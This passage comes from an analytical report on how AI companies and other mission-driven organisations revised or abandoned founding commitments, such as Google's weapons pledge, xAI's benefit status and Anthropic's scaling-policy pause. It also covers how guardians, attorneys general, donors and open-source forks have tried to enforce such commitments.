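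Critics reply that DeepMind's remaining independence depends on who leads it. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) reported that Hassabis stepped aside as chief executive in August 2026, after staff complaints and several prominent departures. Engineers quoted in Fortune's *Google's DeepMind is having an identity crisis* (2026) feared that losing him would break down the "firewall" between the laboratory and its parent company. Google disputes this and says DeepMind keeps its research autonomy.

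Before they sold the company, the founders were in their strongest position to demand an independent board. After the sale, Google could simply refuse. The founders could still threaten to resign, but they would have had to leave their models and computers behind.

### Google's pledge on weapons and surveillance

In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, in which the company's AI helped the US military analyse drone footage. That June, Google published a set of AI Principles that listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons and any surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. It also said it would keep working with armed forces in other areas and would adapt its approach as it learned. Google's managers had written the list and could change it without anyone else's permission.

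Google removed its list of things it would refuse to build in February 2025, after about six years and eight months. It now promised human oversight and respect for international law and human rights, but no longer ruled out building anything specific. Hassabis and James Manyika, another senior Google executive, explained that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead.

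Since 2018, Russia had invaded Ukraine and drones had become central to that war, so someone who opposed military AI in peacetime could reasonably conclude that democracies now needed it. Critics reply that AI weapons were no less harmful than before, but that refusing to build them had become more expensive because OpenAI and Anthropic had both started taking defence work.

The extent of what Google removed supports the critics' case. A new military threat might justify an exception for certain weapons, but it hardly explains why Google also dropped its explicit ban on abusive surveillance. Google could answer that its promise to respect human rights still rules out the worst surveillance.

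*Demis Hassabis on the new coming age* also reports that Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, later resigned after trying to stop Google from signing an agreement with the US Department of War. By this account, the agreement lets the department use Google's models for practically anything, including autonomous weapons. This is a critic's summary of one man's story, but if the terms are as he describes, the agreement would have violated Google's 2018 list.

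### xAI's benefit status

The company behind xAI was formed on 9 March 2023, according to *Filing History* (2023), a record from SilverFlume, Nevada's business portal. The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure* reported that the company registered as a benefit corporation, Nevada's equivalent of a PBC, to "create a material positive impact on society and the environment, taken as a whole". That wording comes from Nevada's statute rather than from the founder, and every benefit corporation in the state has the same purpose.

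Nevada makes benefit corporation status harder to drop than Delaware does. The Nevada Legislature's *Benefit Corporations* (2026) requires approval from the holders of two-thirds of the votes in every class of shares, including shares that normally have no vote. A merger that would end the status needs the same approval.

But the status imposes only weak duties, as it does in Delaware. Directors need not put the public first, and they don't have to pay damages if the company fails to benefit anyone. *Elon Musk's xAI jumps on the bandwagon of rich startups benefiting humanity* adds that only a director or a large shareholder could bring a claim.

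By May 2024, at most fourteen months after it was formed, xAI had given up its benefit corporation status. It made no announcement, and the broadcaster CNBC found the change in state records only in August 2025. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce the risks of AI, still listed xAI as a benefit corporation. xAI has since become part of SpaceX, Musk's rocket company. If xAI had still been a benefit corporation then, any class of its shareholders could have blocked a merger that ended that status.

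xAI doesn't seem to have given a reason. The best defence comes from Musk's testimony in his lawsuit against OpenAI, which Ortutay (2026), in *Elon Musk gets testy on the stand*, reported. He said that his for-profit companies, among them Tesla and SpaceX, were all "socially beneficial". If a company can do good without a legal label, and the label demanded little of it, the public lost little when xAI dropped it.

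Critics find it hard to accept that Musk's xAI dropped its public purpose in 2024, the year he sued OpenAI for abandoning its mission. According to Local News Matters, he admitted in court that xAI is a for-profit business and has not released its latest models as open source. His two positions are not strictly inconsistent. He says OpenAI took donations as a charity and then stopped behaving like one, whereas xAI's investors always expected a profit. But this doesn't explain why xAI took on a public purpose, or why it dropped it without telling anyone.

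### Anthropic's promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which tied safeguards to what its models could do. For instance, if a model could help someone make biological weapons, the company had to adopt stricter protections against misuse and theft. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic as saying that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures.

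Anthropic removed that commitment after two years and five months, in version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. The chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy propose changes to it. The board consults the trust that oversees the company before approving the changes, but the trustees cannot veto them.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced the commitment to pause with promises that depend on what competitors do. These mainly cover "highly capable" models, such as those that could fit two years of AI progress, at the recent pace, into one.

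- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own until it can make a strong case that the risk of catastrophe is contained. This promise lapses when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that case, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.
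- If one competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to do so, but will not necessarily delay.

Nothing here commits Anthropic to delay in a close race against even one careless competitor.

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. First, it had found that tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests didn't prove that the risk was high either. Second, governments had acted more slowly than it had hoped. Third, it thought that no company could provide some of the strictest safeguards alone. It cited the research organisation RAND, which had reported that security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible". Anthropic argued that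 an open revision was more honest than defining its future safeguards so loosely that it would always comply.

Critics say Anthropic had led people to expect a promise it could not back out of. The dispute was about whether the company's policy meant "binding ourselves to the mast", as Odysseus did so that he could not steer towards the Sirens. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a discussion on LessWrong, includes a concession that it had been easy to get this impression and that Anthropic was responsible for it. A critic there says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company and that he should hold it to account. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders believe Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now consider such commitments worthless.

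Anthropic did accept new obligations. It promised to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. If it justifies going ahead largely by arguing that competitors create the same risk anyway, both the board and the trust must approve the report. That gives the trustees a formal say they did not have before, although the board needs only to consult them before taking it away. Anthropic has continued to revise the policy, and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect in July.

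### New facts or higher costs?

| | DeepMind's independence | Google's 2018 list | xAI's benefit status | Anthropic's pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording | No weapons (reported condition of sale); later, a proposed mixed board | No weapons, and no surveillance that violates international norms | "Material positive impact on society and the environment" | Pause training if safety procedures fall behind |
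| Who could change it | Google | Google's managers | Two-thirds of every share class | The board, after consulting the trust |
| What changed | Google ended the talks | Google removed the list | xAI dropped the status | Anthropic made delay depend on its competitors |
| Reason given | Little in public | Global competition and the need for democracies to lead | None found | Unclear tests, slow governments, limits of acting alone |
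| How long it lasted | Over five years of talks, without agreement | 6 years 8 months | 14 months at most | 2 years 5 months |

A company has good reason to change a promise if new facts show that keeping it would now harm the people it was meant to protect. If the promise has only become harder to keep, the company just has more to gain by breaking it. These cases are hard to tell apart when competitors are close behind.

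Anthropic warned that if careful developers paused while others pressed on, the least careful would set the pace and the world might be less safe. That would be a good reason to abandon a pause, but Anthropic conceded that the situation "has not yet arisen". It also wrote that it had recognised from the start that one company might be unable to provide the later safeguards alone, and had hoped governments would be helping by then. The main new facts were therefore that governments weren't helping and that the tests were less conclusive than expected. Inconclusive tests are an odd reason to drop a pause, since Anthropic had responded to unclear results by applying the stricter safeguards anyway.

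In a statement to Business Insider, quoted by Firstpost, Anthropic gave "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation as reasons. The statement doesn't settle whether Anthropic had learned something or was tired of the sacrifices its promise required. Anthropic has not published how close it was to a pause or what it expected to lose by pausing.

Google's change looks like a mixture, with a stronger case on weapons than on surveillance. xAI's change can't be judged, because the company gave no explanation to test. Google revised nothing when it ended the DeepMind talks, because it had never agreed to the independent board. The weapons agreement would be a clearer breach if the reported condition of sale was as firm as the critic says.

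*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025, since updated) recommends that companies publish a log of every change with the reasons for it. It credits Anthropic with explaining version 3.0 of its safety policy in detail, which it says xAI and Google DeepMind did not do for changes to theirs. It cautions that a company may tighten its internal practice while loosening its public wording, or the reverse.

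### How often do companies keep their promises?

These four cases attract attention because something changed, so they can't show how often promises fail. They would look the same if AI companies had made a hundred promises and kept the other ninety-six. They do show how easily the people in charge can make a change once they want one. No one outside the company and its shareholders had to consent in any of the four cases. Even xAI's two-thirds rule protected the public only if enough shareholders wanted it to.

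Surviving promises are hard to count as successes because some have never been tested. OpenAI's promise to assist a rival has been in its Charter since 2018, but OpenAI has never had to act on it.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a count of kept promises. The researchers divided eight commitments that 16 companies had made to the US government into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company pays outsiders to report flaws in its AI systems. Two of them separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76 per cent and settled the rest by discussion with their co-authors.

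The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80 and Google with 77, while Apple came last with 13. The companies did worst on protecting their models' weights from theft, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. The paper gives the average for that commitment as 17 per cent in one place and 22.9 per cent in another, but only 17 matches the individual scores it describes.

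These figures measure what companies disclose, which may differ from what they do. A company that guards its weights well but says nothing about it gets a zero, even though secrecy about security may be sensible. A figure of 53 per cent therefore doesn't mean that companies broke the other 47 per cent of their promises. Other scores are too generous. Several companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and images although they make no models that produce either.

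The Midas Project, a group that campaigns for AI companies to keep their commitments, checked a later set of promises. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 companies undertook to publish policies for evaluating severe risks. Most of them missed at least one part of the undertaking, according to the Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025). Requiring companies to meet every part is a demanding test. The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* reports that commitments tend to give way when they conflict with releasing a model.

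The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Anthropic still ranked first in the index, with a C+.

*Silent Revision* (2026) compared twelve pairs of earlier and later versions of companies' safety policies and found 306 material changes to existing commitments. Of these, 230 (75 per cent) weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it elsewhere. The share stayed between 67 and 78 per cent when any one company was left out, so the result didn't depend on a single company. Changes to the thresholds that trigger safeguards often removed a number, which makes it harder to show later that a company has crossed the threshold.

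The 75 per cent figure excludes 173 commitments that companies added over the same period. If each counted as an improvement, the share of weakening changes would fall to 48 per cent. But an added commitment may be much less demanding than the one a company removed, so neither figure shows whether the policies became weaker overall.

Companies were also more open about strengthenings than about weakenings. Where the researchers could compare a change with the company's own account of its revision, the company had not mentioned 70 per cent of the weakenings (130 of 187) and 52 per cent of the strengthenings (28 of 54). In that respect, xAI's silence was more typical than Anthropic's long public defence.

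## What happens when guardians act, and who can act when they do not?

Guardians openly defied their company's funders at the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's from 2021 and at OpenAI in 2023, and lost both times. Each board had some legal right to decide, but other people controlled the staff, money and contracts it needed to carry out its decision. If guardians fail to act, American law mostly leaves enforcement to state attorneys general, and donors can seldom sue.

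### Five days at OpenAI

On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive and removed him from the board. They announced that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". Their legal position was very strong. The nonprofit controlled the for-profit subsidiary, and its directors apparently had no duty to make money for investors. Every investor had received a notice advising them to view the investment "in the spirit of a donation".

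Microsoft had committed up to $13 billion to OpenAI and learned of Altman's dismissal only minutes beforehand. As Fried and Reiter recount, it publicly supported the interim chief executive, Mira Murati, while privately pressing the directors to reinstate Altman. Other investors and OpenAI's senior managers did the same. One manager told the directors that they could not have a duty to let the company die. A director answered that the company's destruction "could be consistent with the board's mission".

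On 19 November the directors replaced Murati with another interim chief executive, Emmett Shear, and told staff that dismissing Altman was the only way to defend the mission. Microsoft then announced that Altman and some of his colleagues would join it to lead a new research team. The next day about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft unless the directors resigned. Murati signed their letter, and so did Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and one of the four directors who had dismissed Altman. On 22 November the board gave in. Altman returned as chief executive, and three of those four directors left the board.

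The directors could dismiss employees but could not make them stay. Microsoft supplied OpenAI's computing power and held a licence to its technology, so anyone who moved there could have continued much the same work outside the nonprofit's control. The directors would have kept the mission but would have had hardly anyone left to carry it out. They also weakened their position by giving no public example of what Altman had concealed. Employees deciding whether to sign the letter could weigh the board's one vague sentence against a popular chief executive, a pending share sale and a job offer.

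### Ben & Jerry's and its owner

When the consumer-goods group Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to share power with an independent board. Independent directors held nine of the eleven seats and chose their own successors. They had "primary responsibility" for the company's social mission, and the board could stop the chief executive from licensing the brand in ways that damaged its integrity. Unilever appointed the chief executive and controlled everything else, including finance and operations. The two sides kept their disagreements private for two decades. According to the board, its objections persuaded Unilever in 2008 not to close a factory in Vermont.

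In July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied West Bank was inconsistent with its values. At the board's insistence, it told its Israeli licensee, Avi Zinger, that it would not renew his licence at the end of 2022. But the chief executive controlled the company's website and had a sentence added to the announcement saying that Ben & Jerry's would stay in Israel "through a different arrangement". The directors had to send their objection to the broadcaster NBC.

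Zinger sued. In June 2022 Unilever settled by giving him the rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the West Bank indefinitely, under the Hebrew and Arabic versions of the name. The directors sued Unilever over this transfer and settled in December. Unilever promised $5 million for human-rights groups, and later agreed to spend $2 million a year buying almonds from Palestinian farmers or helping them in other ways. In 2024 an arbitrator found that Unilever had acted reasonably in refusing to fund the first groups chosen by the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal. That November the directors sued again, claiming that Unilever had broken its promises and blocked the company's statements on Gaza. Unilever denied this.

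In 2025 Unilever stopped funding the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, a charity that had received about $5 million a year, after a dispute over an audit. It then moved its ice-cream brands into a separate company, Magnum, which changed Ben & Jerry's bylaws that December. A retroactive nine-year term limit made Mittal and two other independent directors ineligible, and the rest of the independent directors resigned rather than sign a new code of conduct. In early 2026 only the two directors appointed by the owner remained.

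In August 2026 a federal judge dismissed seven of the former directors' ten claims and part of an eighth, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026). He held that the merger agreement gave neither the independent directors nor the foundation a right to sue on the company's behalf, even over the appointment and removal of directors. The directors may still challenge the new eligibility rules and sue on their own behalf over the missed payments. Unilever had therefore promised the directors authority in 2000 without giving them a reliable way to enforce it.

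Days later Ben & Jerry's chose three new independent directors and said it intended to replace its foundation. *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga* (Wells-Spackman, 2026) reports that Ben Cohen, one of the founders, considers the appointments improper, while the company says they follow the merger agreement. In September Magnum filed counterclaims against Mittal, alleging, among other things, that she channelled about $350,000 from the foundation to a nonprofit she had founded (News India Times, *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Anuradha Mittal Fostered Toxic Culture*). Her lawyer calls this part of a campaign to intimidate her, and she is suing for defamation. Mint's *Ben & Jerry's founders explore deal to separate ice cream brand from Magnum* reported that by late October the founders were exploring a plan to transfer the company to its employees, but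 that Magnum said it was not for sale.

Cohen also says the brand now avoids criticising the Trump administration. The company disputes this. It told Food Processing, for *While Ben Cohen Continues To Fight* (2026), about its recent campaigns on immigration enforcement and voting rights, and about a flavour it promoted with the slogan "Fudge Fascism". But activism that helps to sell ice cream doesn't need a guardian to protect it. The independent board mattered most when a position was likely to cost the owner money, and the new directors have not publicly faced such a choice.

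| | OpenAI, November 2023 | Ben & Jerry's, from 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Guardians' legal power | Control of the whole business | Social mission and use of the brand |
| Staff | Nearly all threatened to leave with Altman | Reported to a chief executive whom Unilever chose |
| Money | Came from Microsoft and other investors | Controlled by Unilever, later Magnum |
| Contracts | Microsoft supplied computing power and held a licence | Unilever transferred the Israeli rights |
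| Guardians' decision | Reversed after five days | Defeated after eleven months |
| Guardians themselves | Three of the four left | All had gone by early 2026 |

### Should investors be able to dismiss guardians?

People usually worry that guardians will do too little and let profit come first. Fried and Reiter argue that guardians may also do too much. Since investors cannot remove them and their pay does not depend on success, they may take a stand that costs investors a lot of money and damages the mission.

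Fried and Reiter call this combination "double trouble" and find it in both cases. The directors of Ben & Jerry's wanted to stop sales in the West Bank, but Zinger, who had held a licence that could expire, ended up owning the rights. OpenAI's directors thought they could not trust Altman to run the company safely, but he stayed and most of them left. Several researchers known for caution later founded competitors.

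Fried and Reiter's remedy is an override that lets a large majority of investors dismiss the guardians, as Anthropic's original design did. Investors might never need to use it. Fried told Gioino (2026), in *Harvard Law*, that guardians who knew investors could remove them would probably back off before a dispute went that far. He said guardians could still push the company in a certain direction, but not too far. Fried and Reiter admit that an override also makes guardians less able to protect society, and they take no position on whether the public would be better off if OpenAI's guardians were easier to remove.

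Fried and Reiter have little evidence, as they partly acknowledge. They know of only three companies with guardians of this kind, and investors had no override at the two that had a crisis. Even if such arrangements failed only a quarter of the time, there would be a one in sixteen chance of both failing. Ben & Jerry's also went two decades without an open conflict. The paper discloses that Fried has been an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected with one of the disputes. An account from someone with no such connection would be useful, though Fried's involvement doesn't make the paper's argument wrong.

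The damage to investors is less clear than the paper suggests. Unilever lost almost $10 billion in market value shortly after the 2021 announcement, but it published disappointing results at about the same time. Fried and Reiter cite one article for the fall whose headline attributes it to commodity prices. Unilever's chief executive announced his retirement during the dispute, but this followed a failed attempt to buy a large health-care business. By Gioino's count, the pension funds of several American states sold almost $1 billion of holdings in protest, which was under 1 per cent of Unilever's value. OpenAI's investors came close to losing everything but then did extremely well, and the company was worth $852 billion by the spring of 2026.

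People also disagree about why OpenAI's directors acted. The law firm WilmerHale investigated for the new board and concluded in March 2024 that the old board had acted because it had lost trust in Altman, not out of concern about product safety or the pace of development. Press reports had described a struggle over how quickly to commercialise AI. Fried and Reiter themselves allow that the directors may simply have disliked Altman. At the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI in 2026, former directors testified that Altman had misled them.

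If the directors dismissed Altman because they couldn't rely on what he told them, they did what any company's directors might do. A board can't supervise a chief executive whose information it doubts, whether its purpose is profit or safety. The crisis would then be evidence of poor preparation, but only weak evidence that mission guardians are reckless. Fried and Reiter reply that the outcome was bad whatever the directors' motives, and that directors who answered to investors would probably have avoided it. That is plausible, but such directors might also have kept a chief executive they had good reason to remove.

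An override would have changed little at OpenAI, where investors and employees forced out most of the directors in five days without one. At Ben & Jerry's, it would have let Unilever dismiss the directors in July 2021 and renew the licence. But it would also have removed the guardians the first time the mission seriously threatened Unilever's business, and they existed to protect the mission in such cases. *Social Mission Impossible* (2024) draws almost the opposite lesson from Ben & Jerry's, arguing that the structure left the company's mission exposed to an unchecked parent. It proposes that parent companies owe subsidiaries with a social purpose duties similar to a fiduciary's.

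Who holds the override also matters. Fried and Reiter wrote before Anthropic's listing. The listing apparently left the override with the founders and employees, so outside investors now get little of the protection that Fried and Reiter had in mind.

Foundation-owned companies are a problem for a general argument against insulated guardians. Outside shareholders cannot dismiss the boards of Danish foundations either, yet many companies owned by these foundations have prospered. Fried and Reiter answer that the foundations mostly want what investors want. The Novo Nordisk Foundation can pay for medical research only if Novo Nordisk keeps making money, whereas OpenAI's mission may require it to give up a profitable product. This distinction is fair, but it narrows the claim, because self-appointed guardians then seem to endanger investors mainly when pursuing their purpose reduces profits.

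A foundation that owns shares also bears part of any financial loss its decisions cause. If a delay reduced a company's value by $10 billion, the Novo Nordisk Foundation would lose about $2.8 billion on its 28 per cent stake, and the OpenAI Foundation about $2.6 billion on its 26 per cent. The directors of Ben & Jerry's had no comparable stake in Unilever, and Anthropic's trustees have none in Anthropic. Owning shares discourages a foundation from making pointless gestures, but it discourages justified delays just as much.

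Two of the directors who left OpenAI, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, reached a different conclusion from Fried and Reiter. They wrote in *The Economist* in 2024 that companies under pressure to make a profit cannot be relied on to govern themselves, and that governments should regulate them. On this view, guardians need support from someone the company's investors and staff cannot force out.

### The attorney general and the Hershey sale

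The state attorney general is the main outside check on an American charity and can investigate it, oppose a transaction in court, and ask a judge to remove directors who breach their duties. California's 2025 memorandum with OpenAI rests on this authority. The authority probably doesn't extend to Anthropic's trust, which is a purpose trust and was not set up as a charity.

Attorneys general have other work and limited staff. Fried and Reiter doubt that those responsible for OpenAI will have the determination, means or political influence to oversee it effectively. Attorneys general are also usually politicians, as the experience of the Hershey fortune's trustees shows.

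Milton Hershey, who founded the chocolate company, left control of it to a charitable trust that runs a school for poor children. In 2002 more than half of the trust's money was in Hershey shares, and that July the trustees announced they were looking for a buyer for the company. Selling would have spread the school's risk and probably made it richer. But many people in the town of Hershey, Pennsylvania, worked for the company and feared for their jobs. The state's attorney general, Mike Fisher, who was running for governor, went to court to stop the sale.

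Fisher argued that he had to protect the wider public as well as the school, and a judge temporarily blocked the sale in September. The trustees had an offer of about $12.5 billion from the chewing-gum maker Wrigley, but voted 10 to 7 to abandon the sale. The state legislature then passed a law requiring such trustees to consider the local community and notify the attorney general before giving up control of a company.

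In 2008, the law professors Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff estimated from movements in Hershey's share price that blocking the sale had destroyed about $2.7 billion of shareholders' wealth, of which the trust lost roughly $850 million. The large rise in Hershey's shares since then doesn't show that the school gained by keeping them, because the stock market has also risen a great deal. The estimate leaves out the value of the jobs and local economy that Fisher said he was protecting.

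Whether Fisher was right depends on whom the trust existed to serve. If it existed only for the children, he used their money to help voters. If Milton Hershey also meant to sustain the town he had built, Fisher may have defended the founder's wishes better than the trustees did. OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity", but only voters in California and Delaware elect the two attorneys general who enforce its purpose. If the best decision for humanity would eliminate many jobs in California, the state's attorney general would have a strong incentive to define the public as narrowly as Fisher's critics say he did.

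### When a court rewrites the founder's instructions

Charities sometimes have good reasons to depart from their founder's instructions, but they need a court's permission to do so. If the purpose has become impracticable, the court can alter it under the doctrine of cy-près. In 1963 the Hershey trust had far more money than its school could use, and a court allowed it to spend $50 million on a medical school and hospital. In 1999 the trustees asked to use surplus income for an institute that would train teachers and study child development. The judge refused because the trust could still spend the money on its own school.

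A related doctrine, called deviation, keeps the purpose and changes a rule about how to carry it out. The best-known modern case concerns the Barnes Foundation, which Albert Barnes founded in 1922 to teach people about art. He assembled one of the world's great collections of Impressionist and modern paintings in a gallery in Merion, a suburb of Philadelphia. He instructed that after his death the paintings stay exactly where he had hung them.

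By 2002 the foundation was running out of money. Its trustees asked a court to let them move the collection to central Philadelphia and enlarge the board from five members to fifteen. Three wealthy charities had offered to help raise $150 million if the court agreed. The judge considered whether the foundation could save itself by selling land and less important works, but found that the move was the least drastic change that would work. The court gave its approval in December 2004. The new gallery opened in 2012 and reproduces the old rooms, with the paintings in their original arrangement.

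The foundation's supporters can say that the court gave up only the location and preserved the teaching and the arrangement of the art. Critics reply that the location was part of what Barnes wanted, since he distrusted Philadelphia's art establishment and had kept his collection away from it. They also suspect that the charities' conditional offer made the move look more necessary than it was. If a donor will rescue a foundation only if it breaks one of its founder's rules, the foundation can truthfully say that it cannot afford to keep the rule.

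Once the attorney general sided with the trustees, nobody with full rights in court was left to defend what Barnes had written. The attorney general's office is supposed to represent the public, and the judge criticised it for failing to test the trustees' evidence. He let a few of the foundation's students take part in a limited way. When opponents of the move later asked him to reopen the case, he ruled that they had no standing, meaning no legal right to bring it.

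An AI charity would probably find it easier to change a specific rule than its overall purpose. Suppose a founder leaves money in a charitable trust to build AI for the public benefit and requires the trustees to publish every model. If publication became dangerous, the trustees could ask a judge to relax that rule to protect the purpose. But the purpose itself could hardly become impossible to fulfil while AI was still useful to anyone. That makes a broad purpose hard to change through cy-près, though trustees may not need to change it, because they can interpret it almost as they like.

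### Donors and *Musk v. OpenAI*

Someone who gives money to an American charity usually cannot sue over how it spends the gift. In 1997, Connecticut's highest court ruled against a foundation that had given the University of Bridgeport money for scholarships in medical fields. The university had closed its nursing school, and the foundation complained that the university had moved the money into its general funds. The court held that only the attorney general could sue, because the foundation had not reserved the right to do so. Donors can write such a right into the terms of a gift, and many states also let the founder of a charitable trust enforce the trust.

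The rule protects charities from rich donors who regret a gift or want to keep control after giving. It also excludes some of the people who know most about what the charity originally promised. Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI illustrates both effects. He helped found OpenAI and gave it $38 million, so he knew what its founders had said to one another, but he also owned a competitor, xAI.

Musk first sued in February 2024, withdrew that case in June and filed another in August. He claimed that his gifts had created a charitable trust, and that OpenAI, Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, had breached it by building a for-profit business. He also claimed that they had unjustly enriched themselves and that Microsoft had helped them. Gold and Delouya report in *Musk loses case against OpenAI* that he asked the court to make them return more than $130 billion to OpenAI's nonprofit, remove Altman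 and Brockman, and undo the restructuring. OpenAI replied that his donations carried no condition that it remain purely a nonprofit, and that he himself had pushed for a for-profit arm and tried to control it.

On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial and about 90 minutes of deliberation, a nine-member jury decided that Musk had sued too late. CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* reports that he had three years to bring his claim, so he could not rely on harm from before August 2021. The jury found that he had known as early as 2021 about the conduct he was complaining of. Its verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it at once, saying that "a substantial amount of evidence" supported it. She formally adopted it two days later.

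OpenAI's lawyer said the verdict confirmed that the lawsuit was a hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor. Musk complained, correctly, that the court had never ruled on the merits. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a legal commentary in Chinese, explains that under the verdict form, jurors were to skip the question of whether OpenAI had breached a charitable trust if they found the claim too late. Two law professors had testified that they saw nothing wrong with the for-profit arm, and one said it had created about $200 billion of value for the nonprofit, but the jury did not have to decide whether they were right.

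Time limits on lawsuits make it hard for donors to challenge mission drift, because a charity may depart from its purpose in small steps over ten years. A donor who sues after the first step may have little harm to show, but if he waits until the change is obvious, a court may rule that he should have noticed it earlier. The limits are also useful, because OpenAI's investors and employees needed to know at some point that nobody could undo their agreements. California gives its attorney general ten years to bring similar claims, so the state can wait longer than a donor to see where a series of changes leads.

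Musk said he would appeal, but he may have to wait, because a party can normally appeal only when the whole case is over and his antitrust claims against OpenAI and Microsoft are still undecided. On 19 May he asked the judge to enter a separate final judgment on the charity claims so that he could appeal immediately. According to Mondaq, as of 10 August 2026 she had not granted the request and he had not filed a notice of appeal. In July she appointed a mediator to try to settle the whole dispute, including the claims still open to appeal. If mediation succeeds, the case will end without any court deciding whether OpenAI betrayed the purpose for which Musk and others gave it money.

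## How have open-source and internet bodies handled succession?

Donors and attorneys general need a court's help to stop leaders who abandon a founding purpose. Users of open-source software can instead leave and take a copy of the program with them. If enough developers leave too, the project continues without the old leaders, who keep its name and offices.

### How a licence lets people leave

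Copyright normally forbids copying or changing a program without its owner's permission. An open-source licence gives everyone that permission in advance. A developer who dislikes a project's direction can therefore start a fork, which continues the project independently from a copy of the code. The owner can publish the next version on worse terms, but people who have the old version may go on using, changing and sharing it.

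Copyleft licences protect later versions as well. The programmer Richard Stallman published the best-known one, the GNU General Public License (GPL), in 1989. Anyone who distributes a modified version of a GPL program must offer the source code and the same freedoms to whoever receives it. If a company improves such a program and sells the result, any customer can ask for the improved code and give it away. Permissive licences, such as Apache's, also allow forks but let a company keep its improvements secret.

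Copyleft has gaps. Under the ordinary GPL, a company that runs its modified program only on its own servers hasn't distributed it, so it doesn't have to share the code. A copyright owner can also ignore the licence, because she doesn't need permission to use her own work. Many companies ask outside contributors to sign agreements that let the company relicense their work, which allows it to drop copyleft whenever it likes. The Linux kernel is much better protected against a change of licence, because thousands of contributors hold the copyright in parts of it and nearly all of them would have to consent.

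### Terraform: the users who left

HashiCorp created Terraform, a program that companies use to set up and manage cloud servers, and published it under the Mozilla Public License, a mild form of copyleft. On 10 August 2023 HashiCorp announced that future versions would carry the Business Source License, which stops competitors from building rival products on the code. Each version returns to the Mozilla licence after four years. HashiCorp could make this change alone because contributors had signed agreements allowing it.

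HashiCorp changed Terraform's licence in August 2023, complaining that other vendors profited from its work without contributing much. It had paid for most of the development, and ordinary users could still run Terraform for free. But several companies had built their businesses on the old terms. Within days, they and other users published a manifesto asking HashiCorp to reverse the change, and on 25 August they announced a fork. Four companies promised to pay for 18 full-time engineers for at least five years. In September the fork joined the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects, under the name OpenTofu. OpenTofu released its first stable version in January 2024.

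The developers of OpenTofu could take the code but not the Terraform name. HashiCorp also restricted its online registry of add-ons to Terraform users, so OpenTofu had to build its own. HashiCorp kept its new licence and many of its customers, and IBM completed a $6.4 billion purchase of the company in February 2025. The fork preserved the old terms for people who wanted them but did not make HashiCorp restore them. Similar pressure worked better on the database company Redis, which tightened its licence in March 2024, faced a well-funded fork within days, and offered an open-source licence again the following year.

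Terraform's open-source code survived after its owner abandoned its promise, but only because companies with money at stake paid people to maintain it. The same licence would have protected a few hundred hobbyists much less.

### Python: the founder who left

Guido van Rossum, who created the programming language Python, had the final say over it for almost three decades under the half-joking title "benevolent dictator for life". On 12 July 2018 he gave up the role, worn out by a bitter argument over a small addition to the language. He declined to name a successor and left the core developers, who have permission to change Python's code, to decide how to govern themselves.

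1. The developers wrote seven competing proposals. One kept a single leader, and others preferred various kinds of council.
2. In December 2018 they ranked the proposals in a vote and chose a five-member steering council.
3. They elected the first council in early 2019. Van Rossum won a seat, but withdrew from the next election later that year.

Python's core developers elect a council after each major release. No more than two council members may work for the same employer, which makes it harder for one company to take over. The core developers can remove a member or the whole council with two-thirds of the votes cast, and they need the same majority to change these rules.

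Python's community outlasted Guido van Rossum's leadership, but it wrote the rules for governing without him only after he stepped down. Waiting that long would be reckless for most organisations. It worked for Python partly because the core developers already did most of the work and anyone could copy the code, so no faction could have seized the language by controlling the servers. Van Rossum also stayed to help, unlike most of the departing magazine editors whom Haveman and Khaire studied.

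Python's core developers elect its council and vote on whom to admit as new core developers. This makes the electorate close to self-perpetuating, though the council itself is not. The millions of people who only use Python have no vote, but those with the skill can fork it.

### Internet names: why a copy is not enough

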